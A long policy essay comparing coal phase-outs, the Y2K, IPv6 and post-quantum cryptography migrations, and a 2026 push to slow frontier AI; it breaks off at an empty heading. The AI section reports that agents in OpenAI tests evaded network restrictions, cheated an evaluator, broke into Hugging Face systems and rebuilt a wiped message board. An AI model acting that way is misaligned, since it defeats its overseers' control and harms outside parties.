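Spanish coal mining employed close to 100,000 people in the mid-twentieth century but fewer than 1,700 by 2017. It survived on subsidies, and a 2010 European Union decision required uncompetitive mines that received them to close by the end of 2018. A new Socialist government took office in June 2018 and spent six weeks negotiating with mining companies, unions and provincial governments.

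*How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) describes the agreement of 24 October, under which 28 mines would close by the end of 2019 and 1,677 miners and subcontractors would lose their jobs. Those over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners got 10,000 euros, 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and access to retraining. The government also promised 250 million euros in support and investment for the affected municipalities from 2019 to 2027.

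That is about 150,000 euros per lost job, less than a tenth of the German regional figure. Spain could pay less partly because its companies and unions had a weak bargaining position. European rules were about to end the subsidies, although some people in the coalfields still hoped the government could renegotiate them. Union and company negotiators told Bolet and colleagues they had wanted a later date, but that the minister had been honest with them from the beginning.

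| | British mines | British coal power | German coal | Spanish mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jobs | About 200,000 in 1984 | Few by the end | About 20,000 in lignite | 1,677 |
| Money for companies | Mines were state-owned | No buyout | Up to 4.35 billion euros for lignite, plus tenders for hard coal | None specified in the agreement |
| Help for workers | Redundancy pay | Ordinary redundancy terms | Income support from age 58 | Early retirement, redundancy pay, retraining |
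| Help for regions | Little until the late 1990s | No special package | Up to 40 billion euros | 250 million euros |
| Time allowed | About 30 years from the strike to the last deep mine | 9 years from the first deadline | 19 years from the commission's report | 14 months |

Coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*. The agreement accounts for only part of this fall, because it covered mines and not power stations, which can also burn imported coal.

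### What happened to the coal regions

Rhoden and Lee compared coal regions with others across the European Union between 2000 and 2022. Unemployment was on average 1.1 percentage points higher in the coal regions, but their output per person grew about 0.2 percentage points a year faster. Output per person rose from 78% of the level elsewhere in 2005 to 84% in 2022, although the absolute gap widened.

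A region can look richer because people have left. Suppose 100,000 people produce 2.5 billion euros a year, or 25,000 each. If 15,000 leave and output falls by a tenth, the remaining 85,000 produce about 26,500 each, which is 6% more, but shops have fewer customers and the council has fewer taxpayers. The people who leave tend to be young and skilled, which makes it harder to attract new employers.

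Lusatia, a lignite region in eastern Germany, has lost many people. ProPublica's *What Germany's Effort to Leave Coal Behind Can Teach the U.S.* reports that Hoyerswerda has shrunk by more than half from 70,000 inhabitants, and that Cottbus has gone from about 130,000 just before the Berlin Wall fell to under 100,000. Much of this decline followed the collapse of East German industry, long before the 2020 coal phase-out law. The population loss helps explain why people there distrust promises of new jobs.

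Early retirement, the most common remedy in European coal regions, quickly lowers unemployment figures and gives older miners a secure income, but it does nothing for their children's job prospects. Retraining has a mixed record. Rhoden and Lee find that it works mainly for people under 50, when it prepares them for a specific occupation and local employers help to design it. A remote town may have no such employers. Rhoden and Lee recommend paying for new economic activity from the start, before the jobs have gone, as Germany is trying to do.

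It is too early to know whether the German money will work. Rhoden and Lee's data end two years after the law passed, but the regional programme runs until 2038. Their comparison also does not separate regions that received a lot of help from those that received little.

### How voters responded

Spain held a general election in April 2019, six months after the mining agreement. Bolet and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces over five elections. The Socialist vote share rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities than in the others, with an uncertainty range of about 0.5 to 3.1 points.

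The effect is small, but a government that closes the main local industry would normally expect to lose votes. An earlier study found that the governing party lost 1.6 points in Spanish municipalities where a company had moved jobs abroad. *Backlash to fossil fuel phase-outs* (2022) found that coal job losses in the United States, where miners had no comparable agreement, raised the Republican presidential vote by about four points in 2012.

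The Socialists did not gain more where more residents were miners, so payments to individuals probably weren't the main reason for the result. They gained more in Asturias, where 31% of mining workers belonged to a union, than in León and Teruel, where about 20% did. Unions had held local meetings to explain the deal, and some of their leaders endorsed the Socialists. But this compares one province with two others, and Asturias may have differed in ways unrelated to unions.

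When Spain voted in April 2019, most of the money was still unspent, and the mines had until the end of the year to close. Bolet and colleagues therefore measured how voters responded to a promise from a party they knew. Their study can't show whether voters remained satisfied after the mines closed.

The German evidence, which covers the period after closures, is less encouraging. Stutzmann (2025), in *Asymmetric backlash against structural economic change*, examined coal mines and power plants that closed between 2007 and 2022. The Social Democrats, the party most associated with coal workers, lost votes in affected municipalities and turnout fell, even though Germany compensated affected groups and involved unions and businesses in the decisions. Many of the closures came before the 2020 law, so the study is not a test of that package, but it suggests that the Spanish gain might not last.

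Discontent may also have causes that compensation doesn't address. *The Coal Phase-out in Germany and Its Regional Impact on Economic Worries* found that people in lignite regions were no more worried about the economy than other Germans, and that the phase-out had not increased their worries. Yet one of these regions, Lusatia, is a stronghold of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which opposes the exit from coal. In The Local's *Proud of our tradition* (2024), a local AfD politician in the Lusatian town of Spremberg calls the end of lignite one of the main reasons for his party's support. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is consistent with a study summarised in Political Science Now's *When the Green Transition Climate Policy Fuels Backlash*, which found that workers in polluting industries turn to the far right when they sense that society considers their work obsolete,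 before any jobs disappear.

Visible local spending may reduce support for the AfD. Heddesheimer, Hilbig and colleagues (2026), in *Can Regional Policy Stabilize Structural Transformation?*, compared federal regional funding in 2021 with the results of three German state elections in 2022 and 2023. In areas with many jobs in high-emission industries, an extra 100 euros of infrastructure funding per resident was associated with an AfD vote share about one percentage point lower. Support for businesses had no statistically clear effect overall. The three states, Lower Saxony, Bavaria and Hesse, are all in the west, so a new railway or laboratory in Lusatia, in the east, may not have the same result.

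### Public support for a coal buyout

Taxpayers also have to accept a buyout, because they pay for it. Arel-Bundock and Pelc ran three online surveys, each of 2,000 American adults. In the first, they told participants that coal caused health problems costing $309 billion a year, and that some people thought the only way to close coal power plants was to pay compensation, at a one-time cost of $80 billion. Participants rated their support from 0 to 10.

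Excluding respondents who chose the middle of the scale, 61% supported the buyout. If a fifth of the sample chose the middle, only 49% of all respondents supported it. The question also presented the plan favourably, saying it would save money in the long run. In a real campaign, opponents would dispute that claim.

The comparison between versions of the question is more reliable because Arel-Bundock and Pelc assigned them at random. Support was about 0.7 points higher on the scale when participants read that the money would go to coal workers than when they read that it would go to the coal industry. One participant wrote that chief executives deserved nothing. The German package does not fit these preferences well, though Germans may not share American attitudes.

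In a later survey, participants ranked possible reasons to oppose a buyout. For coal, the top reason was that industries that harm society don't deserve public money. Economists worry more about the second-ranked reason, moral hazard, which here means that paying one industry encourages others to hold out for the same. When participants in the first survey read the moral hazard argument, it lowered support for buying out coal but had no clear effect on support for a similar plan to compensate tax software companies for simpler tax returns.

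### Overpayment, moral hazard and broken promises

In principle, compensation should equal the profit an owner loses because of the closure, which depends on how long the plant would otherwise have stayed profitable. Suppose a power station earns 40 million euros a year and a new law closes it 15 years early. The owner asks for 600 million. If rising carbon prices would have made the station unprofitable after four years anyway, the loss is 160 million, and paying the full claim would overcompensate the owner by 440 million. If a plant is already losing money, its only value to the owner may be the compensation it could bring.

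A coal plant's owner knows more about the plant's prospects than the government does and has an incentive to exaggerate them. In 2021 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Germany's 4.35 billion euros in compensation for the lignite companies exceeded the profits they would lose. In 2023 it approved RWE's share, 2.6 billion euros. Such sums are uncertain, as estimates for the United States show. Arel-Bundock and Pelc estimated 80 billion dollars by scaling up what the Canadian province of Alberta had agreed to pay its coal plants, while an estimate from 2014 was 50 billion.

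Tenders like those Germany held for hard coal can reduce overpayment. If several owners compete for a limited budget, the owner of a failing plant has reason to ask for little, because a high bid may win nothing. Tenders work less well for lignite, because two companies owned most of the plants. Britain avoided overpaying by first making coal unprofitable with a carbon price, but this requires a government strong enough to impose one.

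Moral hazard is a better reason to limit payments than to refuse them. Compensating coal miners is unlikely to draw young people into mining, and investors who opened a mine in 1970 could not have been counting on a climate buyout. The risk is greater for recent investments and for industries that expect to be phased out next. A company building a gas power station today may well have noticed what Germany paid coal companies, and might expect similar compensation.

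Workers have more reason to worry that compensation will stop. In 2016 a left-wing government in Alberta promised to use carbon tax revenue to top up the income of coal workers who lost their jobs. Some plants began to lay off workers. Voters then elected a conservative government, which abolished the tax and left the support in doubt. Saskatchewan made no such promise, while Ontario kept its commitment to its own coal workers.

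Arel-Bundock and Pelc asked Americans whether they would approve of breaking such a promise. In their example, the coal industry shuts its plants in return for five years of payments, and a new government stops paying after two. Of those who took a side, 43% approved. People who wanted to phase out coal were more likely to approve than those who didn't, so the people who support a buyout may be the least reliable in defending it afterwards. The question was about payments to the industry, and people might be more reluctant to stop paying individual miners.

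Arel-Bundock and Pelc suggest paying more of the compensation upfront, but that makes it harder to avoid overpaying owners, because nobody yet knows how quickly carbon prices would have closed the plant. Workers are easier to pay early, since the government knows a miner's age, wage and years of service on the day the mine shuts.

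## Rebuilding computer systems in use, from the year 2000 problem to new cryptography

When Britain's last coal power station closed in 2024, other plants were already supplying its customers. A bank has no such substitute for its payment system, so it has to keep the old one running while engineers build a new one, then move every account across without losing any. Rebuilds like this rarely destroy an industry, so they don't face opposition like that of the miners or the nuclear companies. The people who delay them are mostly ordinary computer owners who would rather spend the money on something else.

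Managers get little credit for paying to rebuild a computer system. After a successful rebuild, customers have the same service as before, and a manager who has spent $10 million can point only to a disaster that didn't happen. The work may also be of little use until other organizations do theirs, because two computers can use a new cryptographic method only if both support it.

Programmers fixed how most of the world's important computer systems handled dates in the roughly four years before 2000. Network operators have spent three decades moving to a new kind of internet address and are far from finished. Replacing the cryptography that protects online data has gone quickly in web browsers but slowly nearly everywhere else.

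### The year 2000 repair

From the 1960s, programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits. In 1999 a program could work out the age of someone born in 1960 as 99 − 60, or 39. A year later it would get 00 − 60, or −60. The same mistake could stop a pension or make a shop reject a valid credit card. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, published a warning about two-digit years in 1971, but few organisations acted until the mid-1990s. Most programmers had assumed someone would replace their programs long before 2000.

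The thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year, which meant changing every file and program that used a date. A cheaper repair was to make programs read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and all other values as years in the 1900s. This only postponed the problem, and some such repairs, since forgotten, failed in January 2020.

Gartner, a research firm, estimated the worldwide cost of year 2000 repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion. The US government spent about $8.5 billion, nearly four times the $2.3 billion that its Office of Management and Budget had forecast in early 1997. The owners of the systems paid most of the bill. Some of the money went to new machines that they would have needed within a few years anyway, so the extra cost was lower than these totals. The repairs had support from those who gained a lot from them, including consultants, computer makers, programmers who knew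 old languages, and Indian software firms, which won many foreign customers.

Nobody could postpone 1 January 2000, whereas American refiners had won several delays to the limits on lead. Regulators therefore worked backwards from that date. American bank supervisors told banks to finish testing their critical systems by June 1999, and the stock market regulator made listed companies report how ready they were.

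The repair was also easier than the other cases because most of the benefit went to whoever paid for it. Unlike a refinery that removed lead from gasoline to the benefit of strangers, a bank that fixed the dates in its computer systems protected its own business. The bank still depended on its suppliers and other banks, but its own repair was worthwhile even if they failed.

### Lawsuits and the US law of 1999

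In 1997 a Michigan grocery shop sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. The supplier settled for $250,000. Some forecasts of the eventual claims against American companies were as high as $1 trillion.

Fear of lawsuits gave suppliers a reason both to repair their products and to keep quiet about faults, since customers could use what they disclosed as evidence against them. In 1998 Congress limited how honest statements about readiness could be used in court. This probably helped, because customers couldn't plan their own repairs without knowing which of their suppliers' products would fail.

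The Y2K Act of July 1999 went further by requiring customers to notify a supplier before suing and give it up to 90 days to respond and fix the problem. The law capped punitive damages against small firms and, with some exceptions, made each defendant pay only for its own share of the harm. If a failure cost a shop $1 million, and a court found a bankrupt software firm 80% responsible and a solvent computer maker 20%, the computer maker could have owed the whole million under the older rule in many states. Under the Act, it would normally owe $200,000. The Act did not cover personal injuries.

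Limiting liability before a repair is finished can weaken the incentive to finish it. This risk was small because Congress limited liability for year 2000 failures less than six months before the deadline, when most large firms had nearly completed the work. The law's supposed benefit is impossible to measure because so few serious failures occurred that hardly anyone had reason to sue.

### Whether the repair was necessary

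The year 2000 began with only scattered faults. The American military temporarily lost data from some spy satellites. A laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of carrying a child with Down's syndrome. Many people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

Critics' best evidence that the warnings were exaggerated comes from countries and organizations that did little to prepare. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin noted that many American schools and small businesses had made no repairs and got through January 2000 without trouble.

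John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, replied that many of these countries relied less on computers, and that late starters could use repairs others had already made. Software companies corrected a product once and sold the corrected version everywhere, so an Italian firm could benefit from American work without knowing it. But this explanation fits the countries better than it fits schools in Ohio with old machines.

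Both sides can be right about different systems. Suppose checking a program in advance costs $10,000, and an unchecked program has a one in five chance of failing and needing a $15,000 emergency fix. If the program runs a bank's payments and a failure would lose another $5 million, waiting costs about $1 million on average, so the bank should check. If it runs a school's library catalogue and a failure would cost another $500, waiting costs an average of $3,100, which is less than the check. Governments and consultants urged nearly everyone to check, which was good advice for banks and power companies but probably wasted many others' money.

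### Internet addresses, a rebuild without a deadline

Every device on the internet needs an address to send and receive data. The original system, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers published its successor, IPv6, in 1995, with more addresses than anyone is likely to use. A device that uses only IPv4 can't communicate directly with one that uses only IPv6, so a network that adopts IPv6 usually has to run both.

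The central reserve of IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, but nothing stopped working that day. Existing addresses remained valid, and operators shared single addresses among many customers or bought spare ones from each other.

Suppose 100 networks would each pay $100,000 to adopt IPv6, and each would save $2,000 for every other network that had also adopted it.

| Other networks that have adopted IPv6 | Cost to the next network | Saving | Net result |
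|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $0 | −$100,000 |
| 25 | $100,000 | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
| 50 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 99 | $100,000 | $198,000 | +$98,000 |

If all 100 network operators switched, each would be $98,000 better off, a combined gain of $9.8 million. But no operator wants to be among the first 50, and even one that expects everybody to switch eventually has a reason to go last. The increasing returns that Arthur described here favour the old system. An operator that needs 1,000 more addresses can also buy them for, say, $25 each, or $25,000 in total, and they work immediately, whatever other operators do.

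TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*, which uses data from the network company Cloudflare, reports that IPv6 carried 29.5% of web requests in the third quarter of 2026, down from 31.3% a year earlier. Automated programs made a larger share of requests in 2026, and many of them run in data centres that still use IPv4, so the fall may not mean that any network has switched back. Google's count of its own users puts IPv6 at around half. By either measure, the move to IPv6 is incomplete after 31 years.

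India has gone much further. IPv6 carries more than two thirds of requests there from devices that could use either IPv4 or IPv6, according to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*. One likely reason is that Jio, a mobile operator that opened in 2016 and soon had hundreds of millions of customers, built its network around IPv6. Jio had no old network to convert and could not have obtained enough IPv4 addresses.

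### Why today's cryptography needs replacing

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret over an open network. Each has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which it never sends. The method also lets a computer sign a message so that others can check who sent it. Banking, software updates and video medical appointments depend on it.

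Its security rests on calculations that are easy in one direction and impractical in the other. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer. Ordinary computers would take far too long to factor numbers hundreds of digits long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer could solve such problems quickly. Quantum computers exploit physical effects that ordinary computers can't use. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) explains that they are worse than ordinary computers at most everyday tasks but extremely good at a few, including these calculations.

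No existing quantum computer is known to be large enough to break current public-key encryption, though American officials think one could appear in the coming decade. Waiting until then to replace the encryption would be too late for some data, because spies can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a suitable machine exists. OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) notes that storage is expensive, that spies must guess which messages are worth keeping and that frequent key changes limit how much they could read at once. It predicts that these obstacles will only slow a capable adversary.

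By the cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule, some secrets will come out too early if the years that data must stay secret plus the years needed to replace the cryptography exceed the years until a large quantum computer exists. Suppose a clinic must keep each record private for 20 years, replacing its cryptography takes five years, and a large quantum computer will exist in 12 years. A record created and copied today would become readable eight years too soon, and this gap would grow to 13 years for a record created and copied just before the replacement is finished. To protect every record, the clinic would have had to finish the replacement eight years ago.

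Signatures are less urgent. A forger can't use a future computer to impersonate a bank in 2026, so signatures only need to be replaced before such a computer exists.

### New standards, deadlines and the federal bill

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for replacements in December 2016 and received 82 proposals. After years of public attempts to break them, it published three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM establishes shared secrets, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures. Substitutes therefore existed before the threat arrived, unlike most substitutes for CFCs. The standards are free to use, but the new signatures take up more space, which is a problem for devices with little memory.

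In 2022 President Biden set 2035 as the target for reducing the risk to federal systems. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an order that President Trump signed on 22 June, requires the most important civilian systems to use the new methods sooner, by the end of 2030 to establish keys and by the end of 2031 to sign data. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the memorandum that tells agencies how to carry out the order, keeps 2035 as the date for the remaining systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) therefore overstates the change when it describes the federal deadline as moving from 2035 to 2030. Britain also advises large organisations to finish by 2035, with a plan ready by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum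 Cryptography*.

OMB estimated that moving federal systems to new cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, in 2024 dollars. That is about half of what the government spent on the year 2000 repair, adjusted for inflation, but it excludes military and intelligence systems, which the earlier figure included. OMB calls its estimate rough. If it proved too low by the same factor as OMB's 1997 forecast for the year 2000 repair, the cost would be about $26 billion.

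### Who has switched and who will pay

By December 2026, 73% of people's browser connections to Cloudflare used quantum-resistant encryption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. Most users did nothing to get it, because Cloudflare turned it on by default in 2022 and browser makers later added it to regular updates. If the computer at the other end doesn't support it, the browser falls back on the older method, so early adopters lost almost nothing.

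Progress is much slower elsewhere. Only 18% of origin servers, the machines that store websites' content, support the new encryption. The certificates that prove a website's identity still use older signatures. Cloudflare's data cover only its own traffic, which includes much web browsing but little traffic from factory controls or private government networks.

Operators of long-lived equipment face the highest costs because they can't just install an update. Some devices have cryptography built into their hardware, and others lack the memory for new methods. OMB attributes a significant part of the federal estimate to replacing such systems. One old system can also hold up others. If a hospital's new records system requires the new method and a laboratory's doesn't support it, the two can't connect. Tom's Hardware lists aviation, healthcare and industrial control as slow to change, and small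 public utilities have less money for the work than banks do.

Suppose a water company has 2,000 pump controllers that cost $2,000 each, last 20 years and can't accept the new cryptography. It normally replaces 100 a year. With four years' notice of the deadline for switching, it will have replaced 400 in time and must scrap the other 1,600 with an average of eight years left in them, which wastes about $1.3 million. With nine years' notice, the waste falls to about $600,000. Both figures assume that every controller it buys in the meantime supports the new cryptography, since it would have to replace any that don't.

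### What AI changed in 2026

AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography during 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reported findings that affected no system in use. On 30 November the company published theoretical work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It reported no practical threat to either standard, but it expressed less long-term confidence in the type of lattice they use, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026).

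Cryptographers still advised against waiting for better standards in Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*, because anyone who pauses the switch keeps using older methods that a quantum computer could break more easily. One of them, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, recommended combining several methods, so that an attacker would have to break all of them. Vought allows agencies to do this but warns that it is complicated and expensive. Systems that let their owners change methods easily would also help, since the new methods may later need replacing too, as HFCs did.

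On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of military and intelligence systems to move faster. Eight large technology companies backed the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's new standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

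| Operator | Deadline at the end of June 2026 | Deadline in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most important US civilian systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures | Unchanged |
| Other US civilian systems | 2035 | Unchanged |
| Large British organisations | 2035 | Unchanged |
| Cloudflare | 2029 | 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027 |

The findings have therefore changed the plans of a few technology companies but not the official deadlines. Cloudflare (2026) gave AI-accelerated research as a reason for its new date. Anthropic and OpenAI have sensibly not published their methods, but this leaves other operators unable to judge how much sooner they should finish. A hospital, for example, has to decide whether to replace equipment early without being able to check the warning.

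### Which levers moved operators

The year 2000 repair shows how well a fixed date can work, but a later president can postpone the 2030 deadline, and the order makes the work subject to available funds. An agency that misses the deadline may notice no immediate difference, whereas a bank that had not repaired its dates would have noticed within hours. Governments and companies have so far mostly moved their cryptography deadlines earlier, which is encouraging, but the most expensive replacements are still to come.

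Public purchasing rules are more useful for equipment that nobody can update. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. The June order also gave officials 180 days to propose a rule that would require federal contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030. These rules give suppliers who want government business a reason to build the new methods into products they also sell to water companies. A rule for new purchases exempts old equipment, a little like grandfathering, but the exemption ends when the equipment wears out.

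Buying equipment that supports a new method doesn't ensure that anyone will use the method. Goldberg and Voci, in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, credit federal purchasing with spreading IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, but it had at most a modest effect. The government first told agencies in 2005 to prepare their main networks for IPv6, and two decades later most of the requests Cloudflare handles still use the old addresses.

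Liability will probably matter less in the move to new cryptography than it did in year 2000 repairs. The Michigan shop knew when its tills failed and who had sold them. If a spy copies a patient's records in 2026 and decrypts them in 2038, the patient will probably never find out, let alone be able to prove which company was careless.

Defaults have had the largest measured effect. In the year the IPv6 share slipped, the share of requests with quantum-resistant encryption rose from 32% to 57%. A few companies could make that change for billions of people, and they can also put pressure on those who haven't switched. IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz aufs Gas* reports that from 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate issuers that use one common older type of key. Visitors to a website that hasn't replaced its certificate will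 see a full-page warning. Few website owners will risk losing visitors by keeping the old certificate, although the new one doesn't have to be quantum-resistant yet. Google can't put the same pressure on the owner of a pump controller, who will have to buy a new controller.

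## The attempt to slow frontier AI

No AI company can pressure its competitors the way Google can pressure website owners to replace old certificates. In September 2026, the heads of several companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time, agreed that they needed to slow down together. Leading firms asked for restraint and the American president refused, whereas with lead, nuclear power and coal, governments wanted a change and much of the industry resisted.

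### Calls to slow down before September 2026

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in December 2022 that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it too quickly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. More than 30,000 people signed, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), but the leading companies did not pause.

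An accident revived the idea of slowing frontier AI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in OpenAI's internal tests got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a United Nations scientific panel's findings on the incident. No human directed the individual steps, and engineers who noticed odd traffic in May didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the message board that the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

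OpenAI paused its own training because of the break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the industry might have to control its speed to give society time to prepare.

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet, so signing threatened nobody's income. Even so, it was unusual for such senior people to sign. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* lists OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's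 chief executive among them.

### Amodei's September proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up work on the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that more capable agents that behaved just as badly could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

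He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This step would need government support, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can run into legal trouble. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

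Amodei wanted companies to spend longer checking and correcting each model, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. He was not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought the 2023 letter had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn from how current models misbehave, so he believed that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

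Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay's direction was right but its details needed work (Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*). Neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

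### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the proposal the next day, on a visit to Ireland. He said that some guardrails were possible, but that the United States had to keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*). He also wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres that would mainly benefit China (NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*). On 14 September he called the danger a hoax during a phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has also called the risks overblown.

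China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" about AI. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, accusing Washington of trying to hold back Chinese AI and keep control of the technology. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

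Trump thus saw the proposal as a gift to China, while a Chinese state newspaper saw it as an attack on the country. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because the plan would require China's cooperation even though it was designed to keep China behind. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that Amodei also wanted tighter controls on exporting advanced chips to China, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

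Opinion in Congress only partly followed party lines. Republican senator Ted Cruz discussed a law against catastrophic AI risks, and a Republican representative asked for a special session. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that rushed rules could help China but wanted to meet with the industry to agree on safeguards. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, demanded immediate action, and Ro Khanna, another House Democrat, wanted a full pause on self-improving AI.

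### The White House accord and the November proposals

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Huang, signed a one-page accord on what he now called "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside evaluator, and put independent board members in charge of oversight.

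The accord is voluntary, and its controls cover how carefully a company checks its models rather than how quickly it builds the next one. Opponents of a slowdown therefore had to concede little. The accord suggested that governments might later turn its measures into law, which could make it a weak first agreement like the Montreal Protocol, although the Montreal targets were binding from the start.

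In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei still opposed a pause because he thought it would be impossible to achieve, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

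He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had complied with the new law. To restrain China, he also supported the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him about state laws and liability but calls the safety standards that Anthropic presents as a model for others "woefully inadequate". By early December members of Congress had also introduced bills to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law.

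### Who would pay for a slowdown

Investors have already committed enormous sums to rapid progress. The Information, a technology news site, estimated that Anthropic had signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this estimate and note that many of the commitments run for years. In China, Alibaba announced that it would invest more than $53 billion as part of a plan to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all valuable mental work.

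| Group | What it could lose | How easily it could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders in AI companies | The part of the share price that assumes rapid progress | Easily, through the companies |
| Chipmakers | Orders for chips to train larger models | Easily, since there are few of them |
| Data centre builders and their lenders | Income that was going to repay loans | Fairly easily |
| Regions expecting construction | Jobs and tax revenue that have not yet arrived | Through governors and members of Congress |
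| Users, including patients | Earlier access to better tools and treatments | With difficulty, since they are scattered |

Most of these losses are forgone income, which people usually defend less fiercely than income they already have. A company with large debts has more reason to fight a slowdown than one without, because it must keep paying interest even when the expected income doesn't arrive. Suppose a builder puts $2 billion of its own money into a data centre and borrows another $8 billion at 7% interest, so that it owes $560 million in interest every year. If a slowdown leaves the centre empty for two years, the interest comes to $1.12 billion, more than half of the builder's own investment, and could ruin it.

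How much data-centre builders would lose would depend on the kind of slowdown governments chose. Companies use data centres to run existing models as well as to train new ones, so many centres would stay busy if a rule limited the training of stronger models but let companies keep selling existing ones. Shareholders would still lose if the price they paid for their shares assumed that stronger models would arrive sooner.

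Share prices fell on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. The Nasdaq, an American index with many technology companies, was down more than 1% during the day. But in its headlines NDTV Profit also blamed oil at $110 a barrel and bets on interest rates, so we can't infer from the fall what investors thought a slowdown would cost.

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed wage insurance, retraining grants and possibly a basic income for people who lose work to AI. These payments would not help people who lose work to a slowdown, such as an electrician who moved to a small town to build a data centre that was then cancelled.

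### Data centres, elections and public opinion

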